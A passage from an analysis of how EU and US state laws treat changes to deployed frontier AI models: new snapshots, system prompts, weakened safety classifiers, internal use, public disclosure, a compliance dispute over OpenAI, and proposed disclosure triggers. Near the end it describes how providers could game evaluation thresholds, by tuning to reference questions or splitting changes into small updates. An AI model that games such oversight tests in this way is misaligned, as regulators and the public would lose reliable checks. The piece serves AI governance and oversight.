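| Releases a new snapshot with extra training | Updates the documentation form, and the Model Report if the risk case is materially weaker | Publishes a report if the snapshot meets the company's own test |
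| Changes the system prompt | Usually keeps its records current and does nothing more | Almost certainly publishes nothing |
| Weakens the classifier for biology | Probably has to reassess and update the Model Report first | Probably publishes no new report, but must still follow its framework |
| Uses a model only internally | Owes no Model Report before the model reaches the market | Sends the state a confidential risk summary |

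The new snapshot is the easiest case, but even here the answer depends on the size of the change. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its original provider trains further normally counts as the same model. Outsiders who modify someone else's model become providers themselves if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. There is no such threshold for when Larch 2's own makers must update their report.

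A system prompt can remove a warning about kidney disease from a model's answer on ibuprofen, as happened with Larch 2, without affecting the risk of a catastrophe. The laws are designed not to cover such a change. In the EU, a prompt that gave the model new tools or told it to act without asking permission might be covered, because access to tools is a possible material change under the Code.

The Code and SB 53 differ most on the weaker classifier. The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not the systems around them, but signatories accept that they must consider surrounding software when they assess risk. If Larch 2 was acceptably safe only because a classifier blocked questions about pathogens, loosening the classifier removes part of the argument that the model is safe. SB 53 is harder to apply. It defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", which might include a classifier,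 but its examples of modification are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which alter the weights. The company could reasonably conclude that it owed no new report. It would still break the law if it had promised the stronger classifier in its framework. It might also risk making a misleading statement if it kept advertising the old safeguards, though a card that was accurate when published is not obviously false a month later.

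On this reading, Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to add Fable 5's July classifier to its system card. The new classifier made the safeguards stricter, and the weights had not changed.

The AI Act's main duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. Its preamble also exempts some purely internal use but says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations, and lawyers are now arguing over how the Act applies to models that stay inside the company. California and New York explicitly require large developers' frameworks to cover internal use. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, which the company chooses in California and the state office must agree to in New York.

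### What reaches the public

| Document | What the public gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Nothing, unless the provider volunteers it | The form, on request |
| EU Model Report | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full report and its change log |
| State safety frameworks | The text, with redactions | No fuller copy as a matter of course |
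| State transparency reports | The text, with redactions | No fuller copy as a matter of course |
| State summaries of internal risk | Nothing | A summary, usually every three months |
| State incident reports | Anonymised yearly figures | Each report, within 15 days or 72 hours |

The American laws serve the public fairly well at launch, because they require developers to publish the main documents on their websites. After launch, nearly all the useful information goes to officials. Outside researchers could answer many of their questions from the EU's change log for Model Reports, but providers need to publish only a summary of each update and can remove commercially sensitive details. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New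 Legislation* that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials in states without such a law but would not give the public any more information.

Security justifies some of this secrecy, but it hardly justifies withholding the date of a classifier change or the name of the tested snapshot. None of the three laws requires a company to publish either.

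### Evidence of compliance

Large developers now publish system cards at launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and those cards generally contain the kind of information SB 53 requires. This is weak evidence that the law changed anything, because OpenAI and Anthropic had published cards for years. However, some cards were late or missing in spring 2025, before SB 53, which now penalizes a covered release without one. A smaller question is whether OpenAI met the law's requirement to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" when it put GPT-6 Luna's safety results in an appendix to Astra's card.

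In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of a breach of SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in hacking ability. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and OpenAI had launched without them.

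OpenAI denied this and told Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It considered the wording of its framework ambiguous, and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

The dispute is about what the framework meant on the day of release. Good faith would not by itself excuse a breach, because SB 53 allows that defence for misleading statements but not for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would have to show that its reading was right. Because California penalises a company for breaking its own rules, precise rules carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies an incentive to write vague rules.

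OpenAI denies The Midas Project's allegation. Only a court can make a finding, in a case that only California's Attorney General can bring, and SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to announce an investigation. In Europe, the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by December 6. New York's duties have not begun.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall think terms such as "material change" leave too much to the provider. They propose three tests, each with its own duty.

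- **Capability trigger.** The model's benchmark scores shift by more than a set amount, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must repeat the full evaluation that the AI Act requires.
- **Drift trigger.** The model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, even though its name is the same. The provider must update its documentation.
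- **Component trigger.** The provider changes the system prompt, a classifier, the routing, the tools, the computing allowed per answer, or another part of the service. It must log the change within a fixed period, whatever the effect.

A new snapshot of Larch 2 would set off the capability trigger if it was much stronger or refused much less. Otherwise, it would probably set off the drift trigger. The new system prompt would always need a log entry, so the person who asked about ibuprofen could find out why the warning had gone. The weaker classifier would also need a log entry, and a full new evaluation if refusals fell far enough. A model used only inside the company would not set off any trigger, because the proposal covers changes to services that are already deployed. The state laws go further on internal models, through their confidential summaries.

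The component trigger is the most useful of the three for outsiders. It requires no statistics or judgement about what is material, and it would have covered Fable 5's July classifier, the reduced thinking time in GPT-5.2 and the routing in ChatGPT. It would miss faults that the provider doesn't know about, but the drift trigger might catch them if the provider ran the prompts continuously on the live service.

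The other two triggers depend on thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations. A low threshold requires many test requests. A tester needs about 820 harmful requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 87% to 82% at the usual 5% significance level. A large developer can run that many. But if it makes five changes a week and tests each one at the 5% level, it should expect about 13 false alarms a year from changes that had no effect. A stricter significance level would reduce false alarms but require even more requests.

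Providers could also game the thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall expect some to tune their models to the reference questions while behaviour drifts elsewhere. They suggest rotating the questions or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, but concede that neither would fully solve the problem. A provider could instead split one large change into several small ones. If the threshold is five points and each of four updates lowers the refusal rate by three, the rate falls from 87% to 75% without any update crossing the threshold. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would catch this at the second update.

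The burden on providers is a fair objection to full re-evaluation, which can take weeks of experts' time, but a much weaker one to adding a dated line to a log. Makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to disclose certain changes and test again. Abraham and Bucknall cite these industries to show that such duties can work in fast-moving fields, without claiming that the risks are the same. Aircraft, drugs and medical devices change far less often than a chatbot's router, so a workable rule would probably let providers group routine adjustments into one entry and report changes to safeguards separately.

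Even with these measures, outsiders could not check that a log is complete if the provider's terms forbid benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a set period. It would be better to let them give notice after the test, since a provider that knew in advance could treat the tester's account differently.
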